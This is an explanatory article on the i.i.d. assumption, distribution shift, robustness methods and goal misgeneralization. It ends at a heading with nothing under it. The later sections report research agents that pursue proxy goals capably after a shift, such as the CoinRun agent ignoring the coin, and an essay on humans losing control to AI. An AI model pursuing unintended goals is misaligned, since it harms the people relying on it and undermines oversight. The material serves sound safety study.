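# The i.i.d. assumption and why its failure worries AI safety researchers

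## What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees, and what is lost without it

In machine learning, the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption is that all the examples a model receives, in training, testing and use, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Statisticians relied on this idea long before machine learning existed, because it lets them learn about a population from a random sample, and most of the mathematical guarantees in machine learning depend on it. The assumption rarely holds for deployed systems. A diagnostic model is used on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and a chatbot receives requests that nobody thought to collect. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, argue from this mismatch that a system may become unreliable in unfamiliar situations, or may pursue a goal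 its designers never intended.

The i.i.d. assumption combines two conditions that can fail separately. Draws are independent when knowing the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others. Coin tosses are independent because even ten heads in a row don't change the chance of an eleventh. Cards dealt from a single deck are not, because each king dealt makes the next king less likely. Draws are identically distributed when each possible outcome has the same probability on every draw. Throws of a die meet this condition even if the die is loaded, as long as nobody changes the die. If someone swaps a loaded die for a fair one halfway through, the throws are still independent but no longer identically distributed.

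In machine learning, each draw is an example, which consists of an input, such as a photograph, and the correct answer, called its label. Training examples come from the training distribution, and the inputs a model receives in use come from the deployment distribution, which many papers call the target or test distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a system that learns from older patients to treat a blood pressure as normal when it would signal danger in a younger patient. Developers want to know a model's expected error, which is its average error over a whole distribution, but they can observe only its error on a sample.

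### What a held-out test establishes

A model's error on its training examples is a poor guide to its error on new ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the extreme case of a program that memorises every training example. It scores perfectly on those examples and can only guess at anything new. Developers therefore test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but were not used in training. Because the model is fixed before the test, each item is like the toss of a biased coin whose chance of landing on "error" equals the model's expected error. Identical distribution gives every toss that same chance, and independence makes lucky and unlucky tosses average out as they accumulate.

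Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how fast they cancel. For n independent test items and any margin t,

P(|measured error − expected error| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n) at 95% confidence. With n = 10,000, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that fails 5% of the items has an expected error between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size, the task or the shape of the distribution, which is why it is so useful. It is also somewhat conservative. Dive into Deep Learning uses the usual large-sample approximation to calculate that 10,000 items are needed to estimate the error to within one point, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 even if the bound only has to hold in one direction. With either method, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

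Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model that was fixed before anyone looked at the data. As Chan stresses in *Lecture 25 Generalization Bound* (2020), it fails for a model chosen because it did well on that data, since the high score may be due to luck. The inequality can be extended to a choice among M candidates, because the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most M times the chance for a single candidate. The 2 in the inequality becomes 2M, and the margin becomes √(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n). For a million candidates and 10,000 items, the margin is about 3 points, little more than double the margin for one candidate, because M enters only through its logarithm. This calculation requires the candidates to be fixed before anyone sees a score. If a developer designs a second model in response to the first one's result, the second model depends on the test data and the calculation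 no longer covers the outcome.

Training also chooses among candidates, so the same reasoning can connect error on the training examples with expected error. Valiant formalized this in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of rules is learnable in this sense if some algorithm finds, with high probability, a rule with small error, whatever the distribution. The algorithm's running time must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required, and the rule's error is measured on the same distribution that supplies the examples.

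For modern neural networks, bounds based on the training error tend to be correct but too loose to be useful. Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* suggests counting the networks that k parameters can describe at 8 bits each, which gives 2 to the power 8k candidates. With that count, the formula above requires some 28 billion training examples to guarantee that the training error of a small network with one million parameters is within one percentage point of the true error. Real networks generalise well from far fewer. Because the theory can't provide a useful guarantee for such a model in advance, the evidence has to come from a held-out test, which is reliable only if its own i.i.d. assumption holds.

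Even a test that fully satisfies the i.i.d. assumption has trouble ruling out rare failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, an article on small clinical trials, sets this chance to 5% and solves for p, which gives approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, a drug may still cause side effects that no one observed. By the same 5% threshold, 10,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a failure.

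### When test items resemble one another

All these figures assume that the n test items are independent. Test writers often produce items in bulk by writing a limited number of templates and varying the names, numbers or phrasing. A model that fails one variant will probably fail others from the same template, so the extra variants add little information.

The standard correction divides the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. For 10,000 items from 100 templates with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the test is equivalent to about 200 independent items. The correction strictly applies to the variance of the score, but as a rough guide, Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.4 points to nearly 10, and the rule of three's upper bound on the failure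 rate rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. A million items from the same 100 templates would still be equivalent to only about 200 independent items, so a larger effective sample requires new templates.

A correlation of 0.5 is high, but a much lower one still reduces a test's effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, calculates that with 25 items per family and a correlation of only 0.1, a test has an effective sample size of about 29% of its nominal size. The paper also examines a published result for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that was rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the true rate per prompt lies between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response cannot be calculated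 from the published figures. Repeated responses to the same prompt are clearly correlated, since one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the responses sampled.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same structure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) lists widely used reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and recommends a standard error that adjusts for this grouping. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of the questions on each passage right, each passage counts as one observation.

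If the templates are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive, losing independence leaves the score right on average but less precise than it looks. The known fix is to report an error bar that accounts for the dependence.

### Same model, different inputs

A change of distribution does something worse, which a small calculation brings out. Suppose an image classifier always errs on photographs taken at night and errs 1% of the time on everything else. Night photographs make up 0.1% of the training distribution. The expected error there is

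0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 1% ≈ 1.1%.

A held-out test of 10,000 items will contain about ten night photographs. The model gets all ten wrong, and together they add a tenth of a point to its measured error, far less than the 1.4-point margin. Now a customer installs the classifier in security cameras, and night photographs rise to 30% of its inputs:

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 1% = 30.7%.

The model has not changed, and the test correctly estimated its expected error on the training distribution. A test a hundred times larger would have given the same 1.1%, only more precisely. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, explains to safety engineers that learning theory covers only inputs from the training distribution, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly in a region that the training data covered poorly.

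In principle, a developer could have calculated an upper limit on the error rate beforehand using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any single event. A model error is one such event, so if the right answers stay the same, the error rate cannot rise by more than this distance. In the example, only the share of night photographs changes, from 0.1% to 30%, so the distance is 29.9 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 1.1% + 29.9% = 31.0%, and the actual error rate is 30.7%.

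The actual error comes so close to the ceiling because the shift increased the share of a kind of photograph that the model handles badly. If an equally rare kind that the model handles well had grown to 30% instead, the ceiling would still be 31.0%, but the actual error would have stayed near 1%. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) object to the total variation distance because it counts differences between distributions that are irrelevant to the classifiers in question. They also object, on practical grounds, that no finite sample yields an accurate estimate of the distance for arbitrary distributions.

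### The term nobody can measure

Their own bound replaces the total variation distance with something a developer can estimate. For yes-or-no classifiers from a given class, and leaving out a term that shrinks as samples grow, it reads

deployment error ≤ training-distribution error + ½d + λ.

A held-out test estimates the training-distribution error. The divergence d compares only the inputs, so estimating it requires no labels. ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. In practice, a developer estimates d by training another classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The better it does this, the larger the divergence.

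The remaining term, λ, is the lowest total error, summed over both distributions, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions, and good performance in training gives no reason to expect good performance in use. But λ depends on the correct labels for deployment inputs, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, and the developer lacks these labels. With enough of them, the developer could measure the deployment error directly, without using the bound.

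A good deal of research treated λ as a minor detail. Many methods transform the inputs so that training and deployment data look alike, in the hope that a low training error will carry over to deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this backfires. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, deployment inputs between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" from −½ to 1½ and "no" elsewhere. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors, so λ is 0. The transformation adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence between them is zero. But the training inputs that call for "yes" are now in the upper half of that range, and the deployment inputs that call for "yes" are in the lower half.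 Any answer a classifier gives at a given point is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its two error rates always sum to 100%, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a classifier for cats and dogs that is deployed in a world where the pictures are the same but every label is flipped. A model with 1% error in training has 99% error in deployment. The divergence between the two sets of pictures is zero, but λ, the lowest combined error any single classifier can have across both worlds, is 1. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues therefore allows an error of up to 101%, which guarantees nothing. A better algorithm would not help, because unlabelled pictures from the two worlds are indistinguishable and any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below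 50% in both worlds, which is no better than random guessing.

Cats becoming dogs overnight is an unrealistic example, but it shows that no guarantee of low error can hold under every possible shift, at least for a model that receives no labels after deployment. Such a guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how the world may have changed, and the remedies for distribution shift differ mainly in what they assume. Methods that learn from continuing feedback can work without i.i.d. data, but they come with a different kind of guarantee.

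## How deployment data departs from training data, and what robustness research does about it

A distribution shift can change the inputs a model receives, the right answers, or the relation between them. Researchers classify shifts by which of these has changed, because what a developer can still infer from the training data depends on it.

### What can change

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given an input x, stays the same. For example, security cameras may receive far more night photographs than the training set contained, while the correct label for each photograph does not change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists less obvious causes in vehicles and robots, such as a camera that starts to blur, a sensor mounting that degrades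 and vibrates, or more fog than the designers planned for. Some data is missing from training sets because it would be too dangerous to collect.

In label shift, some answers become more common and others less common, but each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. Suppose 90% of people with flu have both a fever and a cough, as do 10% of people without flu. When 1% of patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has about an 8% chance of having it. In an outbreak where 20% of patients have flu and its symptoms are unchanged, the chance rises to about 69%. A model trained before the outbreak will still answer "probably not flu" for such a patient.

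In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, give the example of IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 a new drug proved dramatically effective against tumours with a certain mutation, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines to emphasise testing for it. The drug's approval rested on 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and those four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations.

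An adversary can also choose the inputs. Beery's MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization* (2024) explains the standard attack on image classifiers. The attacker calculates which tiny change to the pixels would most increase the probability the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong answer, makes that change, trims it to stay within a size limit, and repeats. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier may label it an airliner with 99% confidence. Such pictures almost never arise by chance, so a held-out test contains none of them and can't reveal the weakness. The usual defence, adversarial training, runs the attack on every training example and trains the model on the results. This prepares the model only for the kinds of change the developer allowed in the simulated attack.

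### When a system's actions change its inputs

An agent can cause a distribution shift through its own actions. A car trained to imitate a human driver learns from the situations the human got into, but on the road it encounters the situations that its own steering produces.

Suppose the car's policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of the steps along the expert's path, and a task takes 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. But a single mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where it may make a mistake at every remaining step. The chance of leaving the expert's path is at most 0.1, and leaving it leads to at most 100 mistakes, so the expected number is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. For T steps and an error rate of ε, the bound is T²ε, which Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.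 The expected number reaches 10 only if the departures come at the very start. If they are spread evenly over the task, it is about 5, half the bound, so it still grows with the square of T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adds those answers to the training data, and retrains. Over many rounds, the training data comes to cover the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. The expected number of extra mistakes is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the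 total grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the growth can be quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training.

Quadratic growth can be avoided even without such an expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one policy for all time steps from a class that includes the expert's, the performance gap between them grows only linearly with the length of the task. This is because enough complete demonstrations limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, however long the run is. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, performance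 relative to the expert did not worsen as the tasks got longer. Quadratic growth can still occur when the expert acts partly at random.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also drift away from their training data. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compares numerical representations of agents' runs and finds that the covariate shift gets worse as a run proceeds. Agents can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. In Ross and Bagnell's worst case, the average of 10 mistakes similarly comes from one run in ten going entirely wrong while the other nine contain no mistakes.

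### The cleaning robot and the brittle contract

Distribution shift became a standard topic in AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot learned on factory floors, it may use harsh chemicals that damage an office, or try to wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one.

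A model can perform poorly in a new situation and give no sign that its answers are unreliable. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but they can often tell that they might be wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports first-hand that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their wrong answers. A confident wrong diagnosis may never reach a human reviewer, and an automated controller might overload a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as one for whether a route is clear, can fail silently on the same unfamiliar inputs as the system it protects.

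Amodei and colleagues set two aims for a system under distribution shift. It should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Each aim is useful without the other. For example, a diagnostic model that is useless at a new hospital does little harm if it flags every case there for a doctor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares machine learning systems to software components, which come with contracts stating what they will do if their inputs meet certain conditions. Most machine learning systems have an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because they are only guaranteed to work if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check, and the remedies the paper reviews replace it with weaker conditions.

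### Reweighting the training data

One remedy, importance weighting, makes the training data resemble the deployment data by counting some examples more than others. It multiplies the error on each example by p*(x)/p₀(x), the probability of that input in deployment divided by its probability in training. If the covariate shift assumption holds, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the deployment error, and a developer can retrain the model on the weighted data. Estimating the weights requires deployment inputs but no labels.

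The cost is a loss of precision. When night photographs rise from 0.1% to 30% of the inputs, each one gets a weight of 0.30/0.001 = 300, and every other photograph gets 0.70/0.999, or about 0.7. Among 10,000 training items, about ten night photographs now carry 30% of the total weight. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

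10,000² / (10 × 300² + 9,990 × 0.7²) ≈ 110.

After weighting, the 10,000 items have an effective sample size of about 110. The weighted estimate of the error is 30.7% if the sample contains exactly ten night photographs, but about 22% if it contains seven and 40% if it contains thirteen, and the number commonly varies this much between samples. If the training set contains no night photographs, reweighting cannot account for them.

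Amodei and colleagues make the more basic objection that the covariate shift assumption is untestable, because it concerns the right answers to deployment inputs and the developer sees only the inputs. In the earlier example of the flipped cat and dog labels, importance weighting would give every picture a weight of 1, as if nothing had changed. The method can fail silently because only labels from deployment could reveal the problem.

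Other assumptions are easier to check from the inputs. Under label shift, for example, the symptoms in an outbreak must be some mixture of those previously seen in flu patients and those previously seen in everyone else. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong. But methods that rely on such assumptions need a model of how each answer produces its inputs, and they can perform very badly when that model is inaccurate.

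### Assuming less, or training on more

A developer can also avoid modelling the whole distribution. Economists have long used partially specified models, which make assumptions about some features of the data and none about the rest. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a linear relation y = w·x + v, where the noise v averages zero for every input x. Enough data then identifies w, whatever the distribution of the noise, and the same w minimizes average squared error even if the distribution of inputs changes. But few tasks for which people use neural networks have such a simple structure, and it was unclear whether the approach could extend to them.

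A related idea is to model only the errors. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers have the same error rate e, do better than chance, and make mistakes independently. They will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the inputs. A developer who sees them disagree on 32% of unlabelled deployment inputs can solve for e and get 20%. This method can detect bad performance even where good performance is out of reach. But it depends on the mistakes being independent, and two classifiers that both fail at night will agree on wrong answers.

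The third approach is to train on several distributions in the hope that a model that works on all of them will work on a new one. A good reason to try this is that models can learn shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Beery describes one network that recognised where an X-ray had been taken and adjusted its predictions accordingly, and another that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Data from many hospitals makes such shortcuts less useful, provided that the hospitals differ in the relevant ways. A stricter version, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution within a chosen set. The developer still has to choose the set, and the method doesn't cover shifts outside it.

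### What tests under shift have measured

Early benchmarks showed that small changes in the data can lower a model's accuracy. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on it. The WILDS benchmark of 2021 collected shifts that occur in practice. It tests models on tissue samples from new hospitals, wildlife pictures from new camera locations and satellite images from later years.

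These benchmarks assume a fixed task and a known training distribution. Large-scale pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge and varied collection of data, makes many once-unfamiliar inputs familiar, but also makes it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that these models are trained in several stages on different data, and that developers often do not disclose the pretraining data. A coding request in an unusual format may resemble the pretraining data but nothing in the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. The model may then fail to do what the user asked even though it has the knowledge to answer.

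Safety training data can likewise differ from the requests that users make. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) began with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards others had removed. They trained each model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, then tested it on three public sets of harmful requests. To measure the shift, they trained a classifier to tell test prompts from training prompts. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random training prompt, was between 0.964 and 0.998. For two halves of the training data, the AUC was 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

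Before safety training, the models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts, depending on the model and the test set. Standard training reduced the average to 23.5%, and a curriculum that moved from easy to hard examples reduced it to 9.9%. The training therefore generalized, though incompletely, to quite different prompts.

A held-out test would have been a poor way to choose between that new method and an older curriculum method. On Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, the older method picked the safer response in 89.2% of held-out pairs, and the new one in 88.8%. But on the three outside test sets, the older method produced harmful responses 34% of the time on average, compared with 13% for the new one. Distribution shift may not explain the whole reversal, because the held-out test only required ranking two given responses, which is easier than writing a safe one.

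Thin coverage in training explains part of the remaining harm. After standard training, the harmful response rate was 29.7% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and 16.5% for the others. But requests about child sexual abuse made up under 1% of the training prompts and led to no harmful responses, while a miscellaneous category that made up over 10% had one of the worst results. The models as released, with their original safeguards in place, already gave harmful responses to the same tests very rarely, so these rates don't describe them.

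### Recognising the unfamiliar and acting with caution

If no training method covers every shift, a system can still try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and respond carefully. Engineers call this recognition out-of-distribution detection, or novelty detection. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model that reads traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but barely appears in the training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training images. A detector that looks only for unusual inputs could miss this last failure, because the input is familiar. It could also flag an unusual image that the model handles well.

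Detectors that need a sample of the training data are often unusable for language models because nobody outside the developer has such a sample. A model's own uncertainty is the natural substitute. In experiments on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that pretrained models assigned to their answers matched how often those answers were right. Later training to turn the models into chat assistants breaks this match, though answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be correct.

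Detecting a shift is useful only if the system can then do something better than carry on as usual. Amodei and colleagues suggest asking a person, but note that it may be unclear what to ask, and that in an emergency there may be no time. An agent can sometimes gather information instead, for example by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear. Wang and colleagues add that a system can look up a fact, use a calculator, decline to answer or pass the case to a human. They argue that no adjustment to the model itself can handle some inputs, such as questions about events after its training. This is hard to dispute, and they concede that their formal result, that outside resources extend what a system can handle, is true by design. The practical difficulty is choosing the right response, which again requires the system to recognise what kind of problem it faces.

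A recent research agenda makes generalization and caution central to AI safety as a whole. Its premise is that developers presumably would not deploy a system they had seen behave badly in training, so if bad behaviour first appears in deployment, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. More training cannot remove every such difference, because the world keeps changing and training data can leave the right action undetermined. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on surfaces that were always clear, and now finds a vase in the way. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant. The agenda proposes training agents to notice such situations and ask for help, or to do something safe when no help is available.

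Early results are mixed. In video games built so that an agent could competently pursue the wrong goal, sophisticated novelty detectors did worse than a simple rule to ask for help after spending a long time on a level. Adding an instruction to the prompt worked better for language-model agents. Telling them that they could quit, and should do so if they could not rule out harm, raised safety scores by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The gain is substantial for one instruction, although an agent that quits still leaves the task undone.

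The agenda lists exceptions to its opening argument. Developers may have seen a problem in training and failed to fix it, or the problem may have been too rare to show up. Several agents that are each safe alone can cause harm together, and many privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift.

In real accidents, the technical failure may not be the main cause. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, which seems to have been an unfamiliar input. Raji and Dobbe recount that US investigators blamed the crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture". The human operator, whose job was to step in when the software failed, had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on operators' behaviour, though they could have.

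## From distribution shift to wrong goals

An unfamiliar input can make a system incompetent, as when a car's software fails to identify a pedestrian. A distribution shift can also leave a system's skills intact but directed at something its designers did not want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things behave identically and earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent still finds the door, while the second goes just as skilfully to the wrong object.

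### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

Training adjusts an agent according to what it does. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour either. This can happen even when the data would let an observer tell the goals apart. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the lamp. But agents that maximise either lamp light or button presses will press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

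A held-out test can't distinguish such goals either. If the maze agent solves all of 10,000 new mazes with red doors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its failure rate in such mazes. That bound holds whether the agent seeks doors or red things, because the i.i.d. guarantee covers only mazes like those in training.

When the training data don't distinguish the intended goal from other goals, which one an agent learns depends on inductive bias. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn proxy goals that involve simpler features than the intended goal or offer reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about that. Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison but warn that it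 is only an analogy.

The weakest point of the argument is how likely a wrong goal is. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if many objectives fit the training data and only one is intended, most agents that do well in training will have a wrong one. But counting objectives gives their probabilities only if training is equally likely to produce each one, and inductive bias makes some more likely than others. Shah, Varma and colleagues accept in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the argument shows only that training can produce either the intended goal or a wrong one, and that inductive biases will typically make one of these much more likely.

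Competence can survive the shift because training develops skills that earn reward under either goal, such as avoiding obstacles. These skills may carry over to situations where the goals diverge, and better skills can then do more harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates the reward for each outcome. More accurate predictions usually make the agent more competent in new situations. But if its reward estimates are systematically wrong, more accurate predictions help it reach the wrong outcomes more reliably.

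A 2022 essay for newcomers to AI safety argues that distribution shift alone is reason enough to worry about catastrophe, whether or not AI systems have anything like a goal. Today, developers can usually notice a failure, retrain the system and try again. But once AI systems do every job better and more cheaply than people, a company or state that stopped using them would lose out to competitors. AI systems would also do most research, so the world would change faster and move further from their training data. Failures would become harder to notice and reverse, and people could lose control of society's direction.

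If the systems keep learning after deployment, this argument also needs the premise that corrections would come too slowly. It also gives little reason to think that misbehaviour would lead to loss of control. A system that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions could do great damage, but it would not resist attempts to stop it. The worry about loss of control depends on competent misbehaviour, so it matters whether experiments can produce any.

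### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization, which they define as an agent earning little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

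The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for the coin. This failure therefore differs from goal misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both problems.

"Go to the end of the level" could mean "move right" or "move to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued through it every time, which suggests it had learned to move right. The training method uses a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the "actor", the part of the agent that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall. The actor had therefore learned a different proxy goal from the critic that trained it, and this could happen even if the critic's estimates were right.

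Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in mazes where the red line did not block the way to it (n = 102). Nothing in training made shape more important than colour, so whether this is an error depends on what the designers intended.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. In training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then paired it with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. Moving at random would usually have earned it 0 or 1, but by following the bot skilfully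 it got a large negative score. Nobody had designed this agent to fail, but Shah and colleagues did design many of their other examples to show the problem, and they say that these reveal little about how common it is.

### How many telling examples training needs

If an agent learns the wrong goal because training never distinguishes it from the intended one, the natural remedy is to add training situations where the two goals require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further.

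*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies when situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal are too rare in training to prevent goal misgeneralization. In one of its games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, as when the cheese is in the corner. In a distinguishing level, such as most mazes with the cheese elsewhere, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal.

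Suppose that distinguishing levels make up 0.5% of training, and that the return, the total reward from a level, always lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average loss is at most

0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0 = 0.005.

Training rarely finds an exact optimum. If it stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce this policy. The same policy can lose up to 1 per level in a deployment where every level is distinguishing, which is 200 times its average loss in training. As with the rare night photographs, averaging over the training distribution hides the failure.

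The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal in deployment at the expense of the intended one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a policy, which again depends on inductive bias.

Minimax regret training replaces the fixed average with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Regret is how far a policy's return on a level falls short of the best possible return there. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can fill training with mazes where this lowers its return, so a loss of 1 counts as 1 instead of 0.005. The second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum will also come within that margin of the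 best possible return in deployment, however common distinguishing levels become. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it requires the reward to be correct on those levels. Designers may well have overlooked such rare cases when they wrote the reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and regret-based training in three maze games. Ordinary training led to the proxy goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up less than about 10% of the training levels in two games, and less than about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game. Regret-based methods usually learned the intended goal with smaller shares, and all of them did so at 1% in the cheese-in-the-corner game.

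They failed in two ways. When distinguishing levels were too rare, most versions of the adversary did not find enough of them. One regret-based method also did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. It treated the best return seen so far on a level as the best possible. On levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, the same method succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%. Developers usually can't make that calculation outside simple games.

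### Whether these are goals at all

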